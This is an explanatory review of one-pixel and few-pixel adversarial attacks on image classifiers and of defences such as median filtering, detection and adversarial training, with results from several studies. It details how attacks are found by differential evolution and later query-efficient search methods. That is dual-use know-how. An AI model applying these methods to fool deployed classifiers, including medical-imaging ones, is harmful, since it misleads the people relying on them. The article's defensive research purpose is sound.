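# Defending image classifiers against one-pixel and N-pixel adversarial attacks

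## What are one-pixel and N-pixel attacks, and how are they found?

A one-pixel attack changes the colour of a single pixel in an image so that a classifier mislabels the image. An N-pixel attack does the same by changing up to N pixels, each to any colour. Both are adversarial attacks, in which someone deliberately alters an input to make a trained model err. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) made the first systematic measurements of one-pixel attacks in *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks*. Researchers have since proposed defences that filter the image, replace suspect pixels or rebuild parts of the image from surrounding pixels. These defences must work without information about whether an image was attacked or which pixels were changed.

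An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, say 0.7 for dog and 0.2 for cat. It labels the picture with the most probable class, and researchers usually call that class's probability the classifier's confidence. Nearly all the classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which pass small learned filters over the image in many layers, so one pixel's value affects a growing patch of values in later layers.

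Most experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel colour images in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. One pixel is about 0.1% of such an image. ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes in its standard form, is the usual test for larger photographs. Su and colleagues resized its images to 227 by 227 pixels, so one pixel was about 0.002% of each image.

### The attack as a search problem

The L0 distance between two images is the number of pixels in which they differ, regardless of how much each pixel differs. Turning one black pixel white gives an L0 distance of 1. Brightening every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by one step out of 255 gives an L0 distance of 1,024, although hardly any viewer would notice. Most adversarial attacks spread a faint change over the whole image and limit its overall strength. Few-pixel attacks instead limit the number of pixels changed and allow each of those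 pixels to change by any amount.

Write the image as a list $x$ of pixels and the change as a list $e$ of the same length, with a zero wherever a pixel stays as it was. If $f_c$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $c$, an attacker who wants the label $adv$ has to solve

$$\text{maximise } f_{adv}(x+e) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|e\|_0 \le N,$$

with $N=1$ for a one-pixel attack. Attacks that aim at a chosen label are called targeted. In an untargeted attack any wrong label will do, and the attacker can simply push down the probability of the true class. The constraint counts whole pixels here: each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and changing all three still costs only 1.

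On CIFAR-10, a one-pixel attacker can choose from 1,024 positions and 256³ (about 16.8 million) colours, which makes about 1.7×10¹⁰ altered versions of a single image. With five pixels, the number is roughly 10⁴⁹. Attackers therefore need a faster method than trying every change to a colour image. Exhaustive search is practical for small grey images such as those in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits 28 pixels square, which allow only about 200,000 one-pixel changes each. For one MNIST network that misclassified 0.22% of the 10,000 test images, exhaustive search gave a one-pixel attack rate of 2.16%.

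### Differential evolution

To shorten the search, Su and colleagues used differential evolution, an optimisation method that keeps a population of candidate solutions and improves it by combining them. It uses no gradients, so the attacker doesn't need access to the network's inner workings. The attacker submits altered images and reads the class probabilities the network returns.

One candidate is a list of five numbers: the horizontal and vertical position of a pixel and its new red, green and blue values. For an N-pixel attack a candidate holds N such groups of five. The search begins with 400 candidates, with positions drawn evenly over the image and colour values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 127. In each round, or generation, the algorithm then produces 400 children by the mutation rule

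$$x_i(g+1) = x_{r1}(g) + F\,\bigl(x_{r2}(g) - x_{r3}(g)\bigr), \qquad F = 0.5,$$

where $g$ numbers the generation and $r1$, $r2$ and $r3$ are three different members of the population, picked at random. Su and colleagues print a plus sign inside the bracket. This looks like a misprint: Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision*, give the rule with a minus, and the Kyushu group's own follow-up paper describes the term as a scaled difference.

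Suppose the three chosen candidates are (10, 20, 200, 50, 0), (16, 8, 100, 90, 40) and (12, 12, 60, 10, 20). Half the difference between the last two is (2, −2, 20, 40, 10). Adding this to the first gives the child (12, 18, 220, 90, 10), which is two columns and two rows away from the first candidate's pixel and has a somewhat different colour. These steps are long while the population is scattered, and they shrink automatically as the candidates gather around promising pixels.

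The attacker compares each child only with the parent at the same index in the population. The attacker applies the child's pixel change to the image, queries the classifier, and keeps whichever of the two gives the target class the higher probability (or, in the untargeted ImageNet attack, gives the true class the lower probability). Because each child can replace only its own parent, an early success cannot displace the rest of the population, and the search continues in several parts of the image at once.

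The search runs for up to 100 generations. It stops early if the target class's probability passes 50% in a targeted attack on CIFAR-10, or if the true class's probability falls below 5% in the attack on ImageNet. A full run takes about 40,000 queries, or one for every 430,000 possible one-pixel changes to a CIFAR-10 image. The average number of queries needed to produce an adversarial image was between 12,400 and 20,000 on the three CIFAR-10 networks, and 25,600 on ImageNet.

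The attack's success depends on both the search algorithm and the network. Su and colleagues also tried changing random pixels to random colours, which fooled one of their networks on 49.70% of the images, compared with 68.71% for differential evolution. On another network, VGG16, the gap was much wider, at 15.57% against 63.53%. Their account of the search budget is hard to follow, since it mentions both 100 random tries per image and 80,000 evaluations for each method. Vulnerable pixels must therefore be fairly common in some networks. *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021) similarly reports that, for ImageNet networks, an image often has several vulnerable pixels, some on the object and some in the background, and that changing either sort can lead to the same wrong class.

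An image may still be vulnerable after a failed run. Su and colleagues expect that a larger population or more generations would raise their success rates, so those rates are best read as lower bounds on how many images are vulnerable.

### What the rates count

Attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the classifier mislabels, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which images were counted. Clean accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on unattacked images. Defence rate is the share of successfully attacked images that the classifier labels correctly after the defence is applied, unless a study defines it otherwise.

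If a classifier correctly labels 900 of 1,000 test images, its clean accuracy is 90%. An attack that makes it mislabel 270 of those 900 has a success rate of 30%. If a defence recovers the right label for 243 of the 270, its defence rate is 90%. Measuring the same attack on all 1,000 images, and counting the 100 original mistakes as successes, would raise its success rate to 37%. If the classifier labels only 880 of the unattacked images correctly with the defence switched on, clean accuracy falls to 88%, a drop of two percentage points that the defence rate does not measure.

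### Success rates with one, three and five pixels

The best-known success rates come from Su and colleagues, who attacked three networks using Kaggle's CIFAR-10 test images. For each network, they drew 500 images at random and ran nine targeted attacks on each image, one for every other class. They counted an image as fooled if at least one attack worked. The success rates were 68.71% for an all-convolutional network (AllConv), 72.85% for Network in Network (NiN) and 63.53% for VGG16, with a mean of 68.36%. None of the three networks' rates corresponds to a whole number of images out of 500, so the exact counts are uncertain.

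A single targeted attack succeeded much less often, between 17% and 23% of the time, and some pairs of classes were far easier to confuse than others. Attacks could easily make the classifier label a cat as a dog, but hardly ever as an automobile. For one picture of a dog, they could produce each of the nine other labels by changing one pixel.

On ImageNet, the group attacked AlexNet, an early and influential image network, with the same settings, although the larger images have about 50 times as many positions to search. Changing one pixel changed the predicted class of 16.04% of 150 images, or about 24. An earlier version of the paper reported a success rate of 41.22% on 600 validation images, with an average confidence in the wrong class of only about 5.5%. The 16.04% figure comes from a small sample and a single way of resizing the images, and the group warns that other preprocessing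 could change the result.

The one-pixel attack succeeded less often on the original CIFAR-10 test set than on the Kaggle version, fooling AllConv on 22.60% of 500 images, NiN on 35.20% and VGG16 on 31.40%. Su and colleagues give two reasons for the drop. First, the original images contain less noise, so the networks classify them more accurately and confidently, which makes them harder to fool by changing a single pixel. Second, the group attacked only images that the network had classified correctly, whereas the Kaggle experiment used every image and treated the network's prediction as the true label, even when it was wrong.

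The choice of images to count cannot explain much of the gap by itself. The three networks had clean accuracies between 85% and 88%. If that held for the Kaggle sample, and the attack succeeded on every misclassified image and on the rest at the rates seen on the original set, the overall success rates would be between about 33% and 43%, well below 64% to 73%. Most of the difference must come from the images themselves and the networks' lower confidence on them, though the group's small changes to two of the architectures between the experiments may also have contributed. The lower figures are the more useful baseline for judging a defence because they are based on images that the classifier would otherwise have got right.

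Other sources give different numbers for the same attack. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, a survey from January 2018, reports that Su and colleagues fooled three networks on 70.97% of the tested images, at an average confidence of 97.47%. Both figures come from an early version of the preprint, which was later revised, and writers who take the number from the survey repeat it. Zhang and colleagues list 71.66% for NiN instead of 72.85%, which lowers the mean to 67.97%, and *One Pixel is All I Need* (2024), a paper on hidden triggers planted in a model during training, gives 67.9%. These last two discrepancies are trivial, but all of these figures are far higher than the 22.6% to 35.2% on the original test set.

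Changing more pixels raises the attack's success rate. On the Kaggle images, untargeted attacks succeeded 86.53% of the time with three pixels and 86.34% with five. These two rates may not be directly comparable, because according to the caption of the results table the three-pixel attack was on AllConv and the five-pixel attack on NiN, though according to the description of the experiment both were on AllConv. If the caption is right, the gain over one pixel was about 18 percentage points for AllConv and 13 for NiN. Targeted success roughly doubled, to 40.57% with three pixels and 44.00% with five. An older local-search attack that Su and colleagues cite for comparison changed around 30 pixels and reached about 98% on NiN and VGG16, which leaves little room for further gains.

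Changing more pixels can also make an attack less conspicuous. The successful one-pixel changes on the Kaggle images were large, averaging 123 to 145 steps out of 255 in each colour channel. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2018), in *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution*, therefore allowed five pixels and made the search favour small colour changes over success. The average change fell to about 19 steps per channel. The success rates, between 61% and 78% on CIFAR-10, were lower than the earlier five-pixel result for NiN, as expected when the search also has to keep colour changes small.

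| Images | Pixels changed | Network | Untargeted success rate | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle CIFAR-10, 500 per network | 1 | AllConv / NiN / VGG16 | 68.71% / 72.85% / 63.53% | Su and colleagues, 2017 |
| Kaggle CIFAR-10 | 3 | AllConv | 86.53% | same |
| Kaggle CIFAR-10 | 5 | NiN | 86.34% | same |
| Original CIFAR-10, 500 correctly classified | 1 | AllConv / NiN / VGG16 | 22.60% / 35.20% / 31.40% | same |
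| ImageNet, 150 | 1 | AlexNet | 16.04% | same |
| CIFAR-10, small colour changes favoured | 5 | AllConv / NiN / VGG16 | 78.24% / 72.29% / 61.28% | Su and colleagues, 2018 |
| ImageNet validation images | 5 | AlexNet | 31.87% | same |

### Later attacks

Much of the later work tries to get the same result with fewer queries or in less time. RISOPA (rapid imperceptible strong one-pixel attack) first changes each pixel in turn to an extreme colour, which takes 1,024 queries on a CIFAR-10 image, and ranks the pixels by how much this raises the target class's probability. It then adjusts the colours of the 30 best pixels by following the slope of that probability. This works without a broad evolutionary search because the probability changes fairly smoothly with a single pixel's colour and has only a few local peaks.

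*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026), which covers 32 studies, reports that RISOPA is 57 times faster than differential evolution. That figure is presumably for an attacker who stops at the first success. The versions that keep searching for the most confident mistake or the least visible colour are on average 4.8 and 2.6 times faster than earlier methods, respectively.

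Another approach searches for an attack strategy instead of a pixel. In OPPSLA, the researcher supplies a sketch, which is a short program with some conditions left blank, and a random search fills in the blanks. The finished program chooses which pixel and colour to try next based on the classifier's earlier outputs. Morshed and colleagues report that OPPSLA needs about a third as many queries as differential evolution, and that programs found on one network (VGG-16) also work on another (ResNet18). They also warn that the program may overfit to the sketch's conditions.

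For attacks with more than one pixel, Sparse-RS uses plain random search. It holds a set of N pixels with their colours, replaces part of the set at random and keeps the new version if it brings the classifier closer to an error. It is a common baseline for few-pixel attacks that use only a model's outputs. *Black Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi Objective Optimisation* (Williams, 2023) returns to evolving a population and reports higher success rates than Sparse-RS with fewer changed pixels, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, when queries are limited. A defence that holds against the 2017 search may therefore still fail against a current one at the same N.

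Large images still take many queries to attack, because the number of pixel positions grows with the area. In a March 2026 paper, Nam and others address this with OPA4HR, a method that estimates slopes from small trial changes and builds up momentum in directions that help. According to Morshed and colleagues, it cuts the number of queries by about 50.3%, and its targets include ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16, all much deeper than LeNet and the other small networks common in this field.

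Medical images have become a frequent target too. The same review describes a 2025 study of breast-ultrasound images in which a one-pixel attack lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier from 88% to 69%. If the attack corrected no existing mistakes, it fooled the classifier on about 22% of the images it had got right, which is close to the lowest of the rates on the original CIFAR-10 test set. In a study of breast-cancer tissue slides, differential evolution made dividing cells pass for normal ones 91% of the time but was far less successful at the reverse.

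Morshed and colleagues warn against ranking attacks by such figures because the studies differ in their images, networks, aims and settings. They also found almost no tests on vision transformers, a newer architecture that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Nearly all the measurements come from convolutional networks, and Morshed and colleagues decline to guess whether vision transformers are more or less vulnerable to one-pixel attacks.

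## Why is so small a change hard to defend against?

Few-pixel changes are hard to defend against because the attacker can change each chosen pixel by any amount, the effect spreads inside the network, and the altered pixels sit among a thousand or more clean ones. Some researchers argue that altering a pixel by a large amount is instead a weakness of the attack, because it makes the pixel easy to spot and remove.

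### One large change and many small ones

For attacks that spread a faint change over the whole image, a common limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 per value, with values on a scale from 0 to 1. Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences, puts this kind of attack and the one-pixel attack on the same scale. Turning one black pixel white changes three values by 1 each, while the faint attack changes all 3,072 values by 8/255:

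$$\sqrt{1^2+1^2+1^2} = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.73, \qquad \sqrt{3072}\times\frac{8}{255} \approx 1.74.$$

Changing one pixel from black to white in a 32×32 color image moves the image almost as far, in Euclidean distance, as changing every color value by 8 on the 0–255 scale, but the largest change to any single value is about 32 times greater in the one-pixel attack.

On CIFAR-10, changing one pixel moves the image as far in Euclidean distance as changing every pixel by 1/32 as much, because 32 is the square root of the number of pixels. Su and colleagues' successful attacks on the Kaggle images changed the pixel by an average of close to 128 steps out of 255 in each colour channel. A change of 128 steps is equivalent to changing every value in the image by 4 steps. In a 224 by 224 image, even changing one pixel from black to white is equivalent to only about 1.1 steps everywhere. This fits the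 lower success rate on ImageNet, and Morshed and colleagues also note that each pixel carries more weight in low-resolution images and shallow networks.

The usual way to train a network against attacks is adversarial training, which repeatedly attacks the network within a chosen limit and teaches it to label the resulting images correctly. With a limit of 8/255 per value, each of these images lies in a small box around its clean original. A one-pixel attack that changes a value by 0.5 lands about 16 times further out in that direction than any training image, so the network could be right everywhere inside the box and still be wrong there. Widening the box to hold every one-pixel change wouldn't help, because that requires a limit of 1 per value, which would let the attacker replace the whole picture.

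Training with a Euclidean limit is a closer match to few-pixel attacks, because it lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few values. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) found that such training partly reduced the success of few-pixel attacks. Training with either kind of limit helped against a version of their attack that also keeps the changes hard to see. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) found that adversarial training only slightly improved resistance to its few-pixel attack. Some protection carries over, but not enough to rely on, and Zhong, Huang and Liu (2024) instead train directly against few-pixel changes.

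Few-pixel attacks depend heavily on large changes to pixel values. Modas and colleagues first tried an older method that fooled a VGG-16 network on almost 100% of ImageNet images by changing, on average, 0.037% of the pixels. Many of the new values lay outside the permitted range of 0 to 255, so they didn't correspond to real colours. When the group cut these values back to that range, the success rate fell to 13%. A successful method has to take the range into account from the start, as SparseFool does.

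Su and colleagues also see one-pixel attacks as evidence about why adversarial images exist. According to a well-known explanation by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, tiny changes to many values add up to a large change in the network's output. One-pixel attacks succeed without this accumulation across the image, so Su and colleagues suggest that it may not be needed to explain adversarial images.

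### How one pixel's effect spreads

Each value in a convolutional layer is computed from a small window of the previous layer, and the part of the image that can influence that value is called its receptive field. With 3-by-3 filters that move one position at a time, a single pixel can affect a 3-by-3 patch of positions after one layer, 5-by-5 after two and 7-by-7 after three. The first layer of AllConv has 96 such filters, so one pixel can affect up to 864 values there. After 16 such layers, the patch would be 33 positions wide, which is wider than a CIFAR-10 image. In networks that shrink their layers along the way, the patch can cover the full width in fewer layers.

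These numbers give only the possible reach of a change. Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, measured its actual strength with what they call propagation maps. They ran the original and the altered image through the same network and compared the feature maps, which are the grids of values that the filters produce. For layer $i$, they took the largest difference across the filters $k$ at each position:

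$$PM_i = \max_k \left| FM_{i,k} - FM^{adv}_{i,k} \right|,$$

where $FM$ comes from the original image and $FM^{adv}$ from the altered one. The absolute-value bars appear only in the later workshop version by Vargas and Su (2020). Without them the formula would miss places where the attack had raised a value.

In a ResNet, a very deep type of network, the difference caused by a successful attack began as a small spot and widened from layer to layer. In the last layer, it strongly affected more than a quarter of the map, and some differences were nearly as large as the largest values the original image produced there. Averaging over the filters instead of taking the maximum gave a fainter, steadier picture because the difference was concentrated in some of the feature maps.

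The effect of a changed pixel can spread this strongly through the network without changing the label. When Vargas and Su examined failed attacks, the effect faded almost to nothing in one image, but in two others it reached the last layer about as strongly as in the successful attack. The network's confidence in the right class fell from 99% to 52% in one and only from 100% to 99% in the other. Across 1,000 attempts, of which 318 succeeded, the average maps of this spread looked much alike for successes and failures, although the successful pixels tended to lie nearer the centre of the image.

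The maps therefore explain how one pixel can influence the whole network, but not why one disturbance changes the label and another doesn't. Vargas and Su suggest that successful changes may disturb the network's saliency, meaning which parts of the image count most towards the class, but they do not test this. Defenders can also make little direct use of the maps, because computing them requires the unaltered image.

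In a second experiment, the locality analysis, Vargas and Su tested how much the pixel's exact position matters. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images on each of two networks. For each successful attack, they applied the same colour change to one of the eight neighbouring pixels in the original image, and separately to a random pixel.

| | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Successful one-pixel attacks on 5,000 images | 2,934 (59%) | 1,638 (33%) |
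| Same change also works on a neighbouring pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |
| Same change also works on a random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |

Moving the attack to a pixel next to the original one worked about a third of the time, roughly seven times as often as moving it to a random pixel on LeNet and ten times as often on ResNet. Vargas and Su conclude that the vulnerable parts of these networks are receptive fields rather than single pixels or neurons. Neighbouring pixels share most of their receptive fields, so changing either one affects mostly the same values in the next layer. The success rates for neighbouring pixels are also nearly equal in the two networks, even though the networks are very different and the original attack worked far more often on one than on the other.

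That conclusion is plausible but goes somewhat further than the data. Two-thirds of attacks failed when the change was moved to a neighbouring pixel, and a filter gives each position in its window a different weight, so moving the change by one pixel alters the result. Neighbouring pixels also tend to show the same part of an object, which could account for some of the effect. Even so, an attacker who loses one vulnerable pixel has a fair chance of finding another beside it, so protecting a few known positions is not enough.

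### Finding one pixel among thousands

If a defender knew which pixel the attacker had changed, they could usually get close to its original value by averaging its neighbours. The changed pixel is hard to find because clean pixels so outnumber altered ones that even a very accurate detector raises many false alarms.

Suppose a detector always flags the altered pixel and wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean ones. A CIFAR-10 image with one altered pixel has 1,023 clean pixels, so the detector wrongly flags about one of them, and about half of the pixels it flags are clean. A 224 by 224 image has 50,175 clean pixels, so the detector wrongly flags about 50 of them, and only about one in 51 flagged pixels is the altered one.

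Detecting the altered pixel is harder because most images a classifier sees have not been attacked. Suppose a detector catches every altered pixel but also wrongly flags 0.1% of unaltered ones. If one CIFAR-10 image in 100 contains an altered pixel, the detector raises about 102 false alarms for each correct one. If its mistakes are independent, it flags at least one pixel in 64% of clean images. To flag no more than 1% of clean images, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.001% per pixel.

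A defender can avoid this multiplication by judging the image as a whole. AEPecker, described in *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples* (Zuo, Yang and colleagues, 2018), detects attacks by comparing each image with a repaired copy of itself. Its best configuration on CIFAR-10 caught 98.4% of the images from one few-pixel attack and 99.5% from another, and wrongly flagged 2.0% of clean images. Those results are good for a test set in which at least half the images are attacked, but if only one image in 100 were attacked, about two-thirds of the alarms would be false. With an earlier configuration, which had a false-alarm rate of 5.5%, about five alarms in six would be false. Zuo and colleagues stress the false-alarm rate for this reason.

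The errors are also unlikely to be random, because natural images contain isolated bright and dark pixels that carry meaning. At 32 by 32 pixels, a bird's eye or a light on a ship may occupy a single pixel. Zuo and colleagues had a related problem with skies and other bright areas, whose pixels often have extreme values in all three colour channels. Their repair step therefore leaves such pixels alone, which means it also leaves a pixel that an attacker has painted pure white.

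### Does a large change give the attacker away?

Zuo and colleagues, whose paper was earlier titled *AEPecker: L0 Adversarial Examples are not Strong Enough*, nevertheless believe that few-pixel attacks have a built-in weakness. An attacker who can change only a few pixels has to change them a great deal, which makes them stand out from their surroundings. In *Defense against N-pixel Attacks based on Image Reconstruction*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) also assume that an altered pixel differs clearly from its neighbours, and they rebuild the image on that basis.

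Good evidence supports the first half of this argument. Zuo and colleagues followed an attack on 100 CIFAR-10 images and found that as it changed fewer pixels, a larger share of them had values near the top or bottom of the range, reaching about 90% by the end. When the group reran the search along different paths to keep that share below 80%, they succeeded in only 5% of cases. Researchers who design attacks also accept the point. Croce and Hein concede that large changes to single pixels can make an attack detectable, and show an example in which the changed pixels are plainly visible even though they make up only 0.04% of the image. *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) makes the same observation about attacks that limit only the number of pixels.

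Altered pixels also tend to be scattered, so most of them have clean neighbours from which a defender can estimate the original colour. When Zuo and colleagues filled in suspect pixels this way, the classifiers correctly labelled 87.3% of the images from one attack and 96.1% from the other, all of which they had previously got wrong. Filling in pixels also addresses the base-rate problem, because a false alarm does less harm when the defender replaces a clean pixel with a similar colour than when the defender rejects the whole image. Such a defence can flag many pixels, as long as few of them contain detail the classifier needs.

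There is weaker evidence that a large change makes a pixel easy to pick out. The 90% figure is the share of altered pixels with extreme values, and Zuo and colleagues don't report the share for unaltered pixels. If dark shadows and bright highlights are common, an extreme value does little to distinguish an altered pixel. They also tested JSMA and CW-L0, which usually change more than one pixel, rather than the one-pixel attack.

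An attacker can also choose where to make the change. A pixel that stands out against a clear sky may go unnoticed in fur or gravel. Croce and Hein therefore built an attack that can brighten or darken a pixel more where the surrounding values vary more. For each pixel and colour channel, they measure the variation between the pixel and its immediate neighbours horizontally and vertically, and take the smaller result. If the values don't vary in at least one direction, as in a plain sky or along a straight horizontal edge, the attack does not change the pixel.

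This attack fooled standard networks 50% to 70% of the time, less often than the usual attacks that change every pixel. In the example image, the hidden version altered 2.7% of the pixels, nearly 70 times as many as the visible version, which altered 0.04%. On a CIFAR-10 image, 2.7% would be about 28 pixels, compared with one, three or five in the attacks by Su and colleagues.

Attacks can succeed with much less noticeable changes. The five-pixel attack by Su and colleagues that favours small colour changes fooled the networks on most CIFAR-10 images, and they report that few or none of the altered pixels are noticeable. It changes each channel by about 19 steps, so its five changes together move the image by about 0.3 in Euclidean distance, compared with at least 0.8 for their typical one-pixel attack. The earlier attacks made large changes partly because the search did not penalise them.

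These results are compatible with those of Zuo and colleagues, whose attacker tried to use as few pixels as possible. An attacker allowed five pixels can use all five and change each of them less. Zuo and colleagues expect the balance between the number of pixels and the size of the changes to become critical for new attacks. The case for spotting the altered pixel is therefore strongest at N = 1, because the attacker can't spread the change across other pixels and can hide it only by choosing the position well.

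## What does filtering the whole image achieve?

Filtering the whole image treats every pixel the same way before classification, so the defender doesn't need to find the altered one. The main options are a median filter, added random noise, JPEG compression and a denoising autoencoder (a network trained to clean up corrupted images). The median filter has the best evidence. In a test on nine networks, it undid about two-thirds of successful one-pixel attacks, while added noise undid fewer than a third. There is much less evidence on how often JPEG compression or autoencoders restore the right label after a one-pixel attack.

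### How a median filter removes a pixel

A median filter slides a small window over the image and replaces the pixel at its centre with the median of the values in the window. Researchers also call this spatial smoothing, although that term covers other kinds of blurring too. Suppose an attacker has changed the centre of this 3×3 patch of a smooth grey area from 53 to 255:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 52 & 55 & 54 \\ 50 & 255 & 56 \\ 51 & 57 & 54 \end{pmatrix}$$

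In order, the nine values are 50, 51, 52, 54, 54, 55, 56, 57 and 255. The fifth is 54, so the filter replaces 255 with 54, which is one step away from the original value. The filter would also have produced 54 if nobody had changed the image. Averaging the nine values would instead give 76 and leave a visible bright spot.

The median of the nine pixel values stays within the range of the clean values if the attacker has altered at most four. At least five values are then clean, so a median higher than all the clean values would have at least five values below it. But at most four of nine values can lie below their median. The same argument rules out a median below all the clean values. An attacker who alters five pixels can set them all to 255, which makes the median 255. Statisticians call the smallest share of bad values that can push a result arbitrarily far its breakdown point, which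 for this filter is five-ninths.

The limit is tighter for small attacks. Changing one value moves the median by at most one place in the clean ordering, so after $k$ changes the output lies between the clean values ranked $5-k$ and $5+k$. In the example, the fourth and sixth clean values are 53 and 54, so a one-pixel attack can't push the output outside that range, whatever colour it uses.

At the edge of an object, that limit can still allow a large change. If a window holds four pixels at 50 and five at 200, its median is 200. Turning one of the bright pixels black lowers the median to 50, which is still a clean value, but the edge has moved by a pixel. The altered pixel lies in nine windows, so it can affect up to nine pixels of the filtered image.

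The filter removes genuine detail for the same reason that it removes altered pixels. Here is a bright line one pixel wide on a dark background:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 20 & 200 & 20 \\ 20 & 200 & 20 \\ 20 & 200 & 20 \end{pmatrix}$$

A 3×3 median filter erases a bright line one pixel wide on a background of value 20, because six of the nine values in a window centred on the line are 20. The filter cannot distinguish this line from three altered pixels. A line two pixels wide survives because a window centred on either row of its pixels contains six bright values, and straight edges survive for the same reason. The tip of a square corner disappears because only four of the nine values there belong to the square. A bird's eye, or any other detail that occupies a single pixel, also disappears.

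### Early results on few-pixel attacks

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) provided early evidence in *Feature Squeezing* that median filters work against attacks that change few pixels. They observed that these attacks resemble salt-and-pepper noise, the scattered black and white pixels that median filters are good at removing. They tested two attacks, JSMA and CW-L0. JSMA changes the most influential pixels step by step until the label flips, while CW-L0 starts by allowing changes to every pixel and repeatedly rules out the pixels that matter least. On CIFAR-10, CW-L0 changed about 20 to 25 pixels on average and JSMA about 80 to 100, so neither was close to a one-pixel attack.

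For each dataset, the group attacked the first 100 test images that the network labelled correctly. The attacker had full access to the network but didn't know about the filter. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for attacks aimed at the next class in the list, and the second is for attacks aimed at the class the network gave the lowest probability.

| Images | Median filter | Accuracy under CW-L0 | Accuracy under JSMA | Clean accuracy |
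|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 0% / 0% | 27% / 40% | 99.43% |
| MNIST | 2×2 | 39% / 36% | 62% / 56% | 99.28% |
| MNIST | 3×3 | 67% / 59% | 82% / 79% | 98.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 94.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2×2 | 88% / 85% | 84% / 76% | 89.29% |
| ImageNet | none | 0% / 0% | not tested | 69.70% |
| ImageNet | 2×2 | 85% / 85% | not tested | 65.40% |
| ImageNet | 3×3 | 81% / 79% | not tested | 62.10% |

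On CIFAR-10, the unfiltered network got every attacked image wrong, so the accuracies on those images with the filter are also defence rates. These rates are high for attacks that change dozens of pixels, but the filter lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. On ImageNet, the larger window recovered fewer attacked images than the smaller one and lowered clean accuracy more, by 7.6 points compared with 4.3.

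The larger window did better on MNIST, possibly because of how the 2×2 filter chooses a median. Four values have two in the middle, and Xu and colleagues always used the larger of the two. The filter therefore resists one bright altered pixel in a window, or two dark ones, but not two bright ones. On the black background of an MNIST digit, two adjacent white pixels would leave a white mark in the filtered image.

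Other kinds of filtering did much worse against the same attacks. Rounding each colour channel to 16 levels recovered at most 23% of the images from few-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10, because rounding doesn't remove a large change to a pixel. It recovered 84% of the images from CW-L2, an attack that limits Euclidean distance and makes small changes to most of the pixels. Non-local means, which averages similar patches from a wider area, recovered 11% of the CW-L0 images and 32% to 44% of the JSMA images.

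Xu and colleagues intended the filter mainly as part of a detector. The defender classifies both the original and the filtered image and sums the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, giving a score from 0 to 2. If the network gives cat 0.9 and dog 0.1 before filtering, and cat 0.2 and dog 0.8 afterwards, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. This image would count as attacked, because the threshold for the 2×2 median filter on CIFAR-10 was about 1.13. The group chose that threshold to keep false alarms below 5% of clean images, and the detector caught 98% to 100% of successful CW-L0 attacks and 84% to 89% of successful JSMA attacks.

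The group advised against using a filter alone, because an attacker could take it into account. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) soon reported successful attacks on networks that used a median filter.

### Median filtering and noise against one-pixel attacks

*Evaluation of Defense Methods Against the One-Pixel Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Arvidsson, Al-Mashahedi and Boldt, 2023) tested filters against the one-pixel attack itself. It used the original CIFAR-10 images and the same three architectures as Su and colleagues: AllConv, NiN and VGG16. The attack was untargeted and used differential evolution with the same population size and maximum number of generations as theirs.

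They tested four defences, two of which change how the network is trained:

- **Data augmentation** adds altered copies of the training images. The group rotated them by up to 20 degrees, shifted and zoomed them by up to 20%, slanted them and mirrored them.
- **Gaussian augmentation** adds copies with Gaussian noise, which shifts every value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve. The standard deviation was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 steps out of 255.
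- **Spatial smoothing** applies a 3×3 median filter to the image before classification.
- **Gaussian noise at prediction time** adds the same kind of noise to the image before classification.

The group trained each architecture on the original, augmented and noisy data, producing nine networks. They attacked each network on 1,000 test images, then applied the median filter and the noise separately to the images that had fooled it. The attack searched for pixel changes without the filter or the noise in place.

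| Network | Training data | Correct before attack, of 1,000 | Fooled by attack | Rescued by median filter | Rescued by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | original | 801 | 358 | 203 (57%) | 160 (45%) |
| AllConv | augmented | 841 | 304 | 221 (73%) | 85 (28%) |
| AllConv | with noise | 498 | 219 | 123 (56%) | 76 (35%) |
| NiN | original | 854 | 382 | 242 (63%) | 133 (35%) |
| NiN | augmented | 830 | 346 | 255 (74%) | 66 (19%) |
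| NiN | with noise | 850 | 270 | 161 (60%) | 55 (20%) |
| VGG16 | original | 815 | 527 | 364 (69%) | 182 (35%) |
| VGG16 | augmented | 825 | 484 | 353 (73%) | 116 (24%) |
| VGG16 | with noise | 841 | 446 | 279 (63%) | 121 (27%) |

The median filter rescued 2,201 of the 3,336 adversarial images, or 66%. Arvidsson and colleagues understate this in their abstract as half on average. The filter rescued more than half on every network and did best on the three trained with augmented data. Rotating and zooming an image usually blurs it slightly, so those networks may have been better prepared for smoothed images, though the group didn't test this explanation.

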